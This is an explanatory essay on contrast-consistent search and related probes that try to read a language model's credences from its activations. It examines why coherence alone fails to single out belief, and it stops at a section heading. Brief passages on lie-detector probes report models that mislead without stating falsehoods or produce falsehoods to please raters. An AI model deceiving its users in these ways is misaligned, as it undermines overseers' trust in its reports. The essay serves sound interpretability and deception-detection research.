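# Probabilistic coherence as a test for reading a language model's credences from its activations

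## What a consistency probe is and what it is meant to read

A language model is a program that predicts text. To answer a question, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, and some researchers try to read the model's beliefs from them. They use a probe, a small separate model that takes the activations as input and returns a value, such as the probability that a sentence is true.

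A consistency probe is trained without labels showing which sentences are true. Its training pushes it only towards values that fit together as probabilities should, so that a sentence and its negation get numbers that add up to 1. The best-known example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. If the method works, it could show what a model takes to be true even when the model's answers are misleading or no human knows the right answer.

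### Activations and probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the" to explain how a language model works. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict what comes next (here, ideally, "Angels", the name of a baseball team). An activation is the list for a given token at a given layer.

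This description fits decoder-only models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's LLaMA, in which information moves only forward through the text. The list at "The" in "The earth is round" therefore cannot reflect the later word "round". If the model computes a verdict on the sentence, it can only appear near the end, which is where probes usually look.

Asking a language model what it believes may not reveal its credences, partly because of how it was trained. A model that learns to imitate human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions, as Burns and colleagues point out, and a model that learns to please human raters may produce falsehoods where the raters cannot check. Asking it what it really believes doesn't solve this, because the same training shapes that answer too. With people, we can also infer beliefs from actions. Someone who keeps buying shares presumably expects them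 to rise, whatever he tells his friends. Levinstein and Herrmann saw little evidence of this kind in the language models of 2023, whose behaviour consisted of producing text.

The simplest probe is a linear one. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss. In the supervised version, people label each sentence true or false, and the penalty grows as the probe's output moves away from the label. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a supervised probe by Azaria and Mitchell, built on 6,084 statements such as the true "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and the false "Alan Turing invented the power loom".

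Another limitation of labels is that people can only label claims they can judge, and the probe learns to predict the label. Nobody can cleanly label "France is hexagonal", or the claim that a higher minimum wage will raise unemployment, as true or false. Yet we often most want to know what a model believes when we have no reliable labels. Training a probe on consistency removes the need for them.

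### Credence and coherence

Belief comes in degrees. A person may be certain of being alive, fairly confident of catching a train, and doubtful about the weather. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, Hanti Lin (2022) gives three rules that credences ought to obey. Take a set of possibilities of which exactly one must hold:

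- the credence in each possibility is zero or more;
- the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1;
- the credence in any proposition equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true.

Suppose tomorrow will bring rain, snow or dry weather, with credences 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The credence that it will rain or snow must then be 0.7, and the credence that it will do neither must be 0.3. By the same reasoning, the credences in any proposition and its negation must sum to 1, because every possibility falls under exactly one of the two. This is the negation rule.

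A set of credences is coherent if some single probability distribution yields all of them. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives an example of incoherent credences, with 0.7 for "the claim is supported" and 0.6 for "the claim is not supported". No distribution yields both. Coherence is a weak requirement, since someone with credence 0.99 that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 0.01 that it isn't meets it despite being wrong.

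The probabilities that models output often fail even this test. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, 480 pairs of questions, one asking whether a certain label applied to a text and the other whether it did not. When they used the probability of "yes" as the first word of the reply, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. When they had the model write out its probabilities instead, the average difference fell to 0.122. Because the results depend on how the probabilities are collected, there is reason to look for a steadier measure in the activations, though there may not be one.

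### Truth, belief, assertion and lie

Even a probe that does well could be tracking any of several things. Take the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false, and let a model's credence in it and its public statement vary:

| Model's credence in the sentence | What the model says | Is the statement true? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Sydney is not the capital | Yes | No |
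| High | Sydney is the capital | No | No, an honest mistake |
| Low | Sydney is the capital | No | Yes |
| High | Sydney is not the capital | Yes | Yes |

To lie is to say what one believes is false, so a liar with mistaken beliefs can say something true by accident, as in the last case. The sentence about Sydney is false throughout, so a perfect truth detector would return the same low number in all four cases. A probe for belief would track the model's credence, a probe for assertion would track its words, and a lie detector would have to register the mismatch between the two.

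When a model is both right and honest, the truth, its belief and its assertion agree. This is mostly the case for simple factual questions, so a probe's high accuracy on them doesn't show which of the three it has found. The probe may also have found something else. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), an experimental study that uses truth probes, lists among its limitations that such probes may track how likely a sentence is rather than whether the model believes it.

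Researchers use the term "lie detector" loosely. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, says it often refers to truth probes that flag a model's output when the model represents it as false. Berger adds that deception is broader than lying, and found that some models reliably mislead without stating a falsehood. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. This definition treats the model's usual answer as its belief, which is a sensible stopgap but again means taking the model at its word. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, sets a stricter requirement, that lie detectors be evaluated on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

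### How contrast-consistent search works

The experimenter starts with a set of yes-no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, which consists of the question completed with "Yes", written x+, and the same question completed with "No", written x−. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form such a pair. For film reviews, the two endings might be "positive" and "negative". One member of each pair is true, but the data include no labels showing which. The experimenter runs the language model, which stays unchanged throughout, on both versions and records the activation at the last token of each.

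The next step is normalization. One member of each pair ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, but the difference in endings is probably easier to detect. A probe that gave 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No" would be perfectly consistent but would not distinguish true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, then do the same for the "No" versions.

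A toy case shows what this subtraction should achieve. In it, an activation is a single number, a "Yes" ending adds 10 and a "No" ending subtracts 10, and truth adds 1 while falsehood subtracts 1. The "Yes" and "No" versions of "Are cats mammals?" come out at 11 and −11. For "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", where the correct answer is no, they come out at 9 and −9. The "Yes" versions average 10 and the "No" versions average −10. Subtracting these averages removes the effect of the ending, leaving 1 and −1 for the cat question and −1 and 1 for the arithmetic question. Real activations are long lists of numbers, and there is no guarantee that the effects of ending and truth simply add together.

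The probe then maps each normalized activation to a number between 0 and 1, giving p(x+) and p(x−) for the pair. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The part in square brackets is the consistency term. It is zero when the two numbers sum to 1. The other part is the confidence term, which is small only when at least one of the two numbers is close to 0. Three pairs of values show how they work together:

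| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

A probe could score perfectly on the consistency term alone by answering 0.5 to everything, or on the confidence term alone by answering 0 to everything. Together, the terms favour a pair like 0.9 and 0.1, and favour 0.99 and 0.01 even more, regardless of how confident the model is. The pair 0.9 and 0.6 does worst because it rates both a claim and its denial as more likely than not.

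The formula for the loss does not include truth values, so, as Levinstein and Herrmann observe, the loss is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best by reporting its actual credence.

To answer a question, the trained probe averages its two estimates of "Yes", p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). If p(x+) is 0.9 and p(x−) is 0.6, the average is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, a weak yes. Swapping the two numbers in every pair leaves the loss unchanged, so training sorts questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on each test set and reported the better one, so no CCS probe can score below 50%. They also suggested a way to identify the groups without labels. If two statements fall in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that both are true must also be false, and the group it falls in is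 the "no" group.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had trained on nine of the ten datasets. The models' own preferred answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for favouring one label, and a probe with access to labels reached 83.7%. Accuracy was often above 80% for particular models and datasets.

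Accuracy varied widely between models. When trained on all the datasets together, the CCS probe reached 84.8% on UnifiedQA, an encoder-decoder model for question answering, but 62.1% on GPT-J, the only decoder-only model tested. A probe trained with labels reached 78.1% on GPT-J, so the model's activations contained a good deal of relevant information that CCS missed.

The experiment closest to the method's purpose placed a misleading preamble of absurd answers before the real question (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, for example). UnifiedQA's own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations may therefore have held knowledge that the model's answers no longer reflected. Burns and colleagues note, however, that a preamble of correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may simply have come from the unusual text. CCS also held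 up only on activations from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. On activations from the decoder, which writes the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

Later results for CCS are mixed. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran it on Llama-2-7b, a decoder-only model, and got 99% accuracy on statements placing cities in countries but 54% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 67%, 63% and 53% for CCS on three benchmarks, compared with 77%, 91% and 68% for a newer method that also works without labels. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 30 of 100 CCS runs on Google's Gemma 3 scored below 90% even on generic factual questions. CCS is no longer a method to pick for its accuracy, but it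 remains the clearest example of the idea that a belief can be recognized by its logical behaviour.

Burns and colleagues claimed in 2022 that a model's knowledge can be found inside it without labels and independently of its output. They put "beliefs" in quotation marks, called the work an initial step, and granted that in practice CCS only finds a direction in activation space that happens to give accurate answers. The method also requires the model to actively evaluate the truth of its input, and they did not know when that condition holds. They did not test models that lie because they knew of no suitable set-up. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) is less cautious, presenting CCS as extracting "latent factual beliefs" and treating the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of truth.

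Inferring a belief from an accurate direction requires an extra assumption. Burns and colleagues supposed that few features inside a language model other than truth would satisfy the consistency conditions, but Schouten and Bloem remark that one would expect the same consistency of any two-valued feature. If a probe has almost zero loss, and its numbers for every sentence and its negation fit together as probabilities should, does that coherence show that the numbers are the model's credences?

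## Why coherence alone does not pick out belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence alone does not pick out belief, because many properties of sentences besides truth yield numbers that obey the laws of probability. A probe that finds such numbers may have found any of these properties. They put the argument in terms of truth because they think of a belief as the model's own representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe this representation as a tag that the model attaches to a sentence and uses to determine its output.

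### The argument from negation

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For any proposition A, a probability function gives A and its negation numbers that sum to 1.
2. A can be any proposition at all, including a compound one such as "x is true and most people believe x".
3. Consistency training checks only whether a probe's two numbers for each pair sum to 1 and whether they are close to 0 or 1.
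4. A probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" can therefore meet the constraint just as well as a probe that tracks truth.
5. So meeting the constraint does not show that a probe tracks truth.

In symbols, let P(x) mean that the sentence x has some property P, and let ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". Then for any probability function Pr,

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

because "not x, or not P(x)" is just the negation of "x and P(x)". The same holds for "x or P(x)" and its negation, "not x and not P(x)".

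Levinstein and Herrmann's alternatives to truth include "true and commonly believed" and "believed by most people". In their later paper, they add "true and easily verifiable", "believed by most Westerners" and "true at world w". A world here is a complete way things could have been. At a world where Australia put its government in Sydney, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true and its negation is false.

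### Does the negated sentence get the right number?

There is a gap between premises 3 and 4. The formula pairs a compound proposition with its own negation, but a probe applies the same test to two different sentences. A probe for "true and commonly believed" tests whether x is true and commonly believed, and whether ¬x is true and commonly believed. Both can be false, because most people may not believe whichever of x and ¬x is true.

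Suppose a model's credence in a sentence is 0.9, and it gives an 80% chance that most people believe the sentence if it is true. Its credence that the sentence is both true and commonly believed is then 0.72. Its credence in the negation is 0.1, and if it gives a 50% chance that most people believe the negation if that is true, its credence that the negation is both true and commonly believed is 0.05. These sum to 0.77, and the missing 0.23 is the model's credence that the true one of the two is not commonly believed. The consistency term is 0.053 (0.23 squared) for a probe that reports 0.72 and 0.05, and zero for one that reports the plain credences, 0.9 and 0.1.

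The general condition is that exactly one member of each pair must have the property. Logic guarantees this for truth, but for properties that involve what people believe, it depends on the questions in the dataset. The table lists the score for the true member of a pair first, then the score for the false one. A score of 1 means that the sentence has the property.

| What most people believe | True | True and commonly believed | Commonly believed | True or commonly believed |
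|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true sentence | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Neither | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The false sentence | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

A pair scored 0 and 0 has a loss of 1, and a pair scored 1 and 1 has a loss of 2. A probe that always answers 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25 per pair. If more than a quarter of the pairs come from the lower two rows, a probe for "true and commonly believed" therefore has a higher average loss than the probe that always answers 0.5. So the argument, as Levinstein and Herrmann state it, overstates how easily these rivals pass the coherence test.

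One way to rescue it is to suppose that the data come from the top row, where all four properties agree. This is realistic for datasets of familiar facts, such as that the earth orbits the sun. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would then have zero loss and perfect accuracy. It would go wrong only on questions where most people are ignorant or mistaken, which are the ones we would most want it for. "Commonly believed" also passes on the bottom row, because it requires only that most people have an opinion, right or wrong.

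An experimenter can resist this by adding facts that a model has probably learned but most people haven't, such as that scandium has atomic number 21. These are easy to add because consistency training needs no labels. But "accepted by the scientific community", another property on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, still gives 1 for the scandium statement and 0 for its negation. Better data can eliminate a particular rival only after someone has thought of it.

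The other rescue is to let the probe score the negated sentence as the complement of the original. It would give 0.72 to the sentence and 0.28 to its negation, where 0.28 is the chance that the original sentence is not both true and commonly believed. (The confidence term would still penalize the 0.28, but a probe can reduce that penalty by pushing its outputs toward 0 and 1.) This requires the activation for the negated sentence to encode whether the original is both true and commonly believed, with the sign reversed. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen, though it sounds contrived.

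CCS can rule out features that have the same value in the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, such as whether the question mentions an animal. A probe that used only this feature would give both versions the same number, so it could not be both consistent and confident. But a model may also represent combinations of features whose value differs between the versions, such as one that has the value 1 when either the text ends in "Yes" or the question mentions an animal, but not both.

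| Text | Ends in "Yes" | Mentions an animal | Combination | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | −0.5 |
| Are cats mammals? No | No | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0.5 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | No | No | 0 | −0.5 |

The combination takes opposite values within each pair, so a probe that reads it can have almost no loss. Normalization doesn't remove it, because the combination averages 0.5 across both the "Yes" versions and the "No" versions, and subtracting that average preserves the difference within each pair. The resulting probe's answer to every question depends only on whether the question mentions an animal. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that models represent combinations of this kind.

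The same construction works for any yes-no feature of the questions, including "the 'Yes' answer is true and commonly believed". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every such feature has a probe with zero CCS loss. They also prove that, with a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, any CCS probe can be turned into one that has the same loss but sorts the questions in any chosen way.

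### How many perfect solutions there are

At any world w, exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true, so the property "true at world w" meets the negation constraint whatever questions the dataset contains. It gives a simpler and stronger argument than the one about common belief.

A valuation assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects the logical relations among them. Each valuation corresponds to an idealized probe that gives 1 to every sentence the valuation makes true and 0 to every sentence it makes false. In every pair, one member gets 1 and the other gets 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The loss cannot go below zero, so every such probe minimizes it. Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, but they can come arbitrarily close.

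With one question there are two such solutions. With two logically unrelated questions there are four, and with n there are 2ⁿ, because each answer can be yes or no. Ten questions allow 1,024. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most of their datasets, and 2⁶⁰⁰ has 181 digits. Only one of these solutions gets every answer right, and at most one matches the model's beliefs, since the model may not have a settled belief on every question. Deciding which of the probe's two groups means "yes" only halves the number of solutions.

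The count assumes the questions are unrelated, because logic rules out some combinations of answers to related questions. For example, Paris cannot be in France but not in Europe. The CCS loss treats each pair separately, so it would be zero even for that combination. Constraints that link different pairs would exclude the combination, but they would not exclude any valuation, since every valuation already satisfies them.

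The model's actual credences may not be among the perfect solutions. If its credence in a sentence is 0.7, a probe that outputs 0.7 for the sentence and 0.3 for its negation has a loss of 0.09 on that pair, while every valuation has a loss of zero.

The confidence term causes this problem, so suppose we drop it and require full coherence instead. The model's credences now pass the test if they are coherent, but every other probability function passes too, and there are infinitely many.

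Supposition is one source of coherent numbers that aren't the model's credences. Say a model has credences of 0.5 in rain tomorrow, 0.2 in snow and 0.3 in dry weather. On the supposition that it won't be dry, we set dry weather to 0 and divide the other two by 0.7, which gives about 0.71 for rain and 0.29 for snow. These numbers are coherent, but the model's credence in rain is still 0.5. The supposition could also be that a novel is accurate or that a conspiracy theory is correct. Numbers like these can help a system predict text, because what comes next in a story depends on what is true in the story.

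A probe can also be coherent because it reports another person's coherent credences, however much they differ from the model's. The majority view of a group, though, can be incoherent even when each member is coherent. If one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B, then a majority believes A and a majority believes B, but only one of the three believes "A and B". A probe for "believed by most Westerners" can therefore pass a test on negations and fail one on conjunctions. The group's average credence avoids this problem because an average of coherent credences is always coherent.

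### Which rivals can a probe find?

All this shows that rivals exist mathematically, but Burns and colleagues claimed only that truth has few rivals among the features in a language model. They also assumed that a small probe trained with labels could accurately read the answers from the activations. On this view, a rival matters only if the model represents it and a simple probe can decode it. Almost all of the 2⁶⁰⁰ solutions are arbitrary lists of answers, and there is no reason to expect a model to represent them.

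The reply is good, but it needs support from a test on new questions. A linear probe has a weight for each number in the activations, often thousands, and a probe with more weights than training sentences can usually fit almost any sorting of them. A low loss on the training questions is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found anything real. An arbitrary sorting should fail on new questions, because nothing in the activations would extend it to them. If the loss stays low on those questions, the probe is probably following something systematic.

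Both sides accept that the matter is then partly empirical. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs show only that rival probes exist, not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Levinstein and Herrmann say that CCS fails if other differences between the sentences are easier to find than truth. They suggest prompting a model to think hard about a sentence, which they hope will make its representation of truth stand out, but they warn that the conceptual problem would remain. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of their paper, reports that in their tests on a LLaMA model, linear probes reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004 with an accuracy of only 53% to 56%, so at least one rival was evidently easy to find.

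What makes a feature easy to find? Laurito and colleagues connect it to variance, a measure of how widely values spread. Pick a direction in activation space, and let X and Y be the positions of a pair's "Yes" and "No" versions along it. After normalization, X and Y both average zero, so the variance of the difference between them is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which gives confident outputs. The last term adds to the total when X and Y tend to have opposite signs, which gives outputs that sum to about 1. A probe trained on the CCS loss will therefore favour directions along which the members of a pair differ most. If truth moves the two versions to 1 and −1, the variance is 4. If some other contrast moves them to 2 and −2, the variance is 16, and training will tend to find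 that contrast instead. Neither truth nor belief appears in the formula, and there is no general reason why a model's beliefs should produce the largest difference.

Researchers can remove some of the other features that satisfy coherence. Laurito and colleagues group similar questions by the average of each pair's two activations, then normalize each group separately. In the animal example, this would separate the animal questions from the rest and remove the unwanted contrast. The method works because the two versions of a question share the distracting feature. It does not remove a character's opinion about the answer, because that opinion reverses within the pair just as truth does. If the character believes that cats are mammals, the "Yes" version agrees with the character and the "No" version disagrees. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not separate a model's knowledge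 from knowledge it is simulating.

The reply from decodability is weakest against this kind of rival. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, including political factions, cultures, believers in superstitions and famous individuals, because this helps them predict internet text. If one of these sets of beliefs is consistent, a probe that reads it will be consistent too. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise expect many structures other than belief to survive tests on larger and more varied sets of sentences.

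There is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that probes pick up such viewpoints. Farquhar and colleagues obtained probes that predicted a character's stated opinion, but they grant that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt were the same. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight existing lie-detection probes on 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They wanted to see whether the probes would flag the characters' falsehoods or follow the characters' beliefs. Many probes failed, particularly at telling correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona prompt. We would expect such failures if a character's viewpoint were easy to decode, but probes can also fail for other reasons. Von Klinski and colleagues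 also blame training data in which truth is correlated with other concepts.

Farquhar and colleagues report a suggestion by Burns that a model may have few enough truth-like features to list, so that one could go through them and identify the model's own knowledge. They doubt that the list would be short. Even if it were, every feature on it would already have passed the coherence test. If a model's own beliefs and those of a character it is playing would both produce a loss near zero, observing such a loss does not change the relative odds of the two. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as whether the model relies on the feature when it produces its answers.

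## What constraints beyond negation add

One response to all these rivals is a harder test. The negation rule relates each sentence only to its denial, but logic also relates it to conjunctions, disjunctions and whatever it implies or excludes. Herrmann and Levinstein want a reading of belief to respect these relations too. A method that reads a model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the sentence that joins them with "and". It should give the same number for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", since both describe the same arrangement.

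Suppose a probe reads 0.8 for a sentence A and 0.7 for a sentence B. Coherence then requires a reading between 0.5 and 0.7 for "A and B". The reading cannot exceed 0.7 because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. It cannot be below 0.5 because A is false with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.3, so the probability that at least one of them is false is at most 0.5. A reading of 0.4 is therefore incoherent, but a test on negations alone would not detect this if the probe reads 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three negated sentences.

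Other logical relations supply further rules. In each row of the table, the readings in the last column break the rule but can still pass the negation test.

| Relation | Rule | Readings that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Pr(A and B) lies between Pr(A) + Pr(B) − 1 and the smaller of Pr(A) and Pr(B) | A 0.8, B 0.7, "A and B" 0.4 |
| Disjunction | Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B) | A 0.8, B 0.7, "A and B" 0.6, "A or B" 0.8 |
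| A entails B | Pr(A) is at most Pr(B) | "Rex is a dog" 0.9, "Rex is an animal" 0.6 |
| A excludes B | Pr(A) + Pr(B) is at most 1 | "The capital is Sydney" 0.7, "The capital is Canberra" 0.6 |
| A and B mean the same | Pr(A) = Pr(B) | "The cup is right of the dog" 0.9, "The dog is left of the cup" 0.5 |

These rules eliminate some rivals that pass the negation test, such as the probe whose answers depend only on whether a question mentions an animal. That probe outputs yes when asked whether cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237, because the question mentions cats, but outputs no for the arithmetic alone. It therefore assigns a higher probability to a conjunction than to one of its parts, which no probability distribution allows.

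### Hess and Levine's measure of incoherence

Real readings will seldom satisfy every rule exactly, so it helps to know how badly they fail. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, propose a single number for this. Take a probe's readings q₁, …, qₙ for n sentences, and look for the coherent credences p₁, …, pₙ that lie closest to them. The incoherence of the readings is their distance from those credences:

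incoherence(q) = the minimum, over all coherent p, of ℓ(p₁, q₁) + … + ℓ(pₙ, qₙ)

Here ℓ is a measure of how much two numbers differ, such as their squared difference. The result is zero exactly when the readings are coherent. For the readings 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the nearest coherent credences are about 0.77, 0.67 and 0.43, and the squared differences add up to about 0.0033.

The idea has a simple geometry. Treat the readings for A, B and "A and B" as the coordinates of a point in a cube. Only four combinations of truth values are possible for the three sentences, and they correspond to four corners of the cube: (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A probability distribution spreads its weight over these four cases, so the coherent credences are the weighted averages of the four corners. Together they fill a tetrahedron, and each of its faces corresponds to one inequality:

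- Pr(A and B) is at least 0;
- Pr(A and B) is at most Pr(A);
- Pr(A and B) is at most Pr(B);
- Pr(A) + Pr(B) is at most 1 + Pr(A and B).

The point (0.8, 0.7, 0.4) lies just outside the last face. The tetrahedron fills a sixth of the cube, whereas the negation rule allows every point in the cube, because any three readings can have matching complements. With more sentences, the coherent credences form a higher-dimensional solid with flat faces, called a polytope, whose corners are the valuations.

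Hess and Levine prove that the consistency term of CCS is a special case of their measure. For a sentence and its negation, coherent credences have the form p and 1 − p. If the probe reads q and q′, the closest such pair has p = (q + 1 − q′)/2, which moves each reading by (1 − q − q′)/2. Let ℓ be twice the squared difference. The incoherence is then

2 × [(1 − q − q′)/2]² + 2 × [(1 − q − q′)/2]² = (q + q′ − 1)²

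which is the CCS term. The formula for p is also the average that a CCS probe uses to answer a question. The earlier readings of 0.9 and 0.6 gave an answer of 0.65, and we can now see that 0.65 and 0.35 are the coherent credences nearest to them.

The measured incoherence depends on the choice of ℓ. Hess and Levine also consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which counts an error more heavily near 0 and 1. By that measure, readings of 0.99 and 0.11 are more than five times as incoherent as readings of 0.5 and 0.6, although both pairs sum to 1.1.

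Hess and Levine suggest extending CCS by training a separate probe on each of several layers, wording each claim in several ways and including many related claims. Ten layers, five claims and four wordings of each claim would give 200 readings, and a single sum over them would measure how far they are from one coherent set of five credences. They suggest using several layers because a model's beliefs, where they exist, may arise from internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. Low incoherence would mean that the heuristics mostly agree, in which case we might say that the model has beliefs about the claims. High incoherence would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the model has no such beliefs or that the probes missed the right heuristics.

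Hess and Levine did not try this on a language model. In their only worked experiment, they guessed the missing letter in words such as "EM*IL" by reconciling two sets of letter frequencies, one based on the letters before the gap and one on the letters after it. Their guesses were right about a third of the time.

### How many rivals remain

Under the negation rule, a probe that outputs only 0 or 1 can label A, B and "A and B" in 2³ = 8 ways, because the rule relates each sentence only to its own negation. Full coherence allows four of these patterns, the corners of the tetrahedron, and only one of the four matches the sentences' actual truth values. The patterns it rules out make the conjunction true when one of its parts is false, or false when both parts are true.

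Adding "A or B" raises the number of patterns that pass the negation test to 16, but the number of coherent ones stays at four. In general, with n logically unrelated sentences and m compounds built from them, the negation rule allows 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ patterns and full coherence allows 2ⁿ. The extra constraints determine the values of the compounds from those of the basic sentences, but they don't limit the values of the basic sentences. With 600 unrelated questions, there are still 2⁶⁰⁰ perfect solutions.

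The constraints still help check whether a probe has found something with logical structure. If a probe sorted sentences at random, its output for each compound would have an even chance of being consistent with its outputs for the parts. With 20 compounds, the chance of passing by luck is about one in a million. Passing is therefore good evidence that the readings follow some valuation, but it doesn't identify which one.

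A valuation can also meet every constraint on negations, conjunctions and disjunctions while having nothing to do with the world. For example, a rule could count every atomic sentence (one without connectives such as "not", "and" or "or") as true and then evaluate the connectives in the usual way. It would make "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Japan" and their conjunction true, and "Paris is not in Japan" false. The rule meets the constraints however complicated the sentences become, and applying it requires only a knowledge of grammar.

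If all the questions were atomic, this rule would give yes every time, and normalization in ordinary CCS would remove it. But a richer test must also include negated and compound questions. The rule then gives yes for some questions and no for others, so subtracting the averages no longer removes it. The broader dataset that excludes the animal probe can therefore fail to exclude this rule.

Constraints from meaning do exclude a rule that counts every atomic sentence as true, because "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" cannot both be true. They also reduce the number of patterns allowed. For the four sentences that name Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne or Perth as the capital, the negation rule allows 16 patterns, and the requirement that exactly one of the four is true allows only four. But one of those makes Sydney the capital, and further constraints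 will not remove it if the rest of the description fits, with parliament meeting in Sydney and the capital on the coast, because any consistent description of a world satisfies them.

A strict test may even favour the wrong candidate. Herrmann and Levinstein do not expect language models or people to have perfectly coherent beliefs, and ask only that a model's beliefs be coherent enough. If a model's own credences contain a few contradictions, then a consistent fictional world, or the opinions of an unusually consistent character, will score better. A looser test would accept the model's own credences, but it would also accept more of the wrong candidates.

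### Who supplies the logic, and how to check it

Constraints on connectives are easy to write, because anyone can join two sentences with "and", and the rules for the result follow from its form. For constraints from meaning, someone has to know that a dog is an animal or that a country has only one capital. They can also make mistakes, such as treating "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Texas" as incompatible when both are true of different cities.

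This knowledge is a form of supervision, even if nobody labels a sentence true or false. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) writes consistency rules and labels in the same notation. A rule has the form "if L holds of these examples, then R holds of them". A label is a rule with an empty condition, so R holds unconditionally. Constraints can therefore range gradually from pure logic to ordinary labels. "A country has one capital" gives less information than "a country's parliament usually meets in its capital", and "the capital of Australia is Canberra" is a label.

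*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) saves labour by automatically generating tests of implication, transitivity, negation and mutual exclusion from knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and relations. But people still have to compile or check these databases, which cover settled matters. Constraints are harder to choose for contested questions. Economists who disagree about whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment may also disagree about what it would imply for prices or hiring, so a constraint linking these claims would build one side's theory into the probe. Using only undisputed logic avoids this problem but rules out fewer rivals.

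The other drawback is the computation required. Hess and Levine's method for finding the nearest coherent credences takes time roughly proportional to the number of sentences times the number of possible cases. Twenty unrelated sentences allow about a million cases, and forty allow about a trillion. A cleverer method will help with some sets of sentences, but the problem is hard in general. If every reading is 1, the readings are coherent exactly when all the sentences can be true together. Checking coherence is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true, and no known method for that is fast in every case.

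In practice, researchers can check small groups of sentences, but this can miss a conflict. Suppose three claims exclude one another and a probe assigns each a probability of 0.4. Any two sum to 0.8, which is within the limit of 1, but all three sum to 1.2, which exceeds it.

### Training a probe on richer constraints

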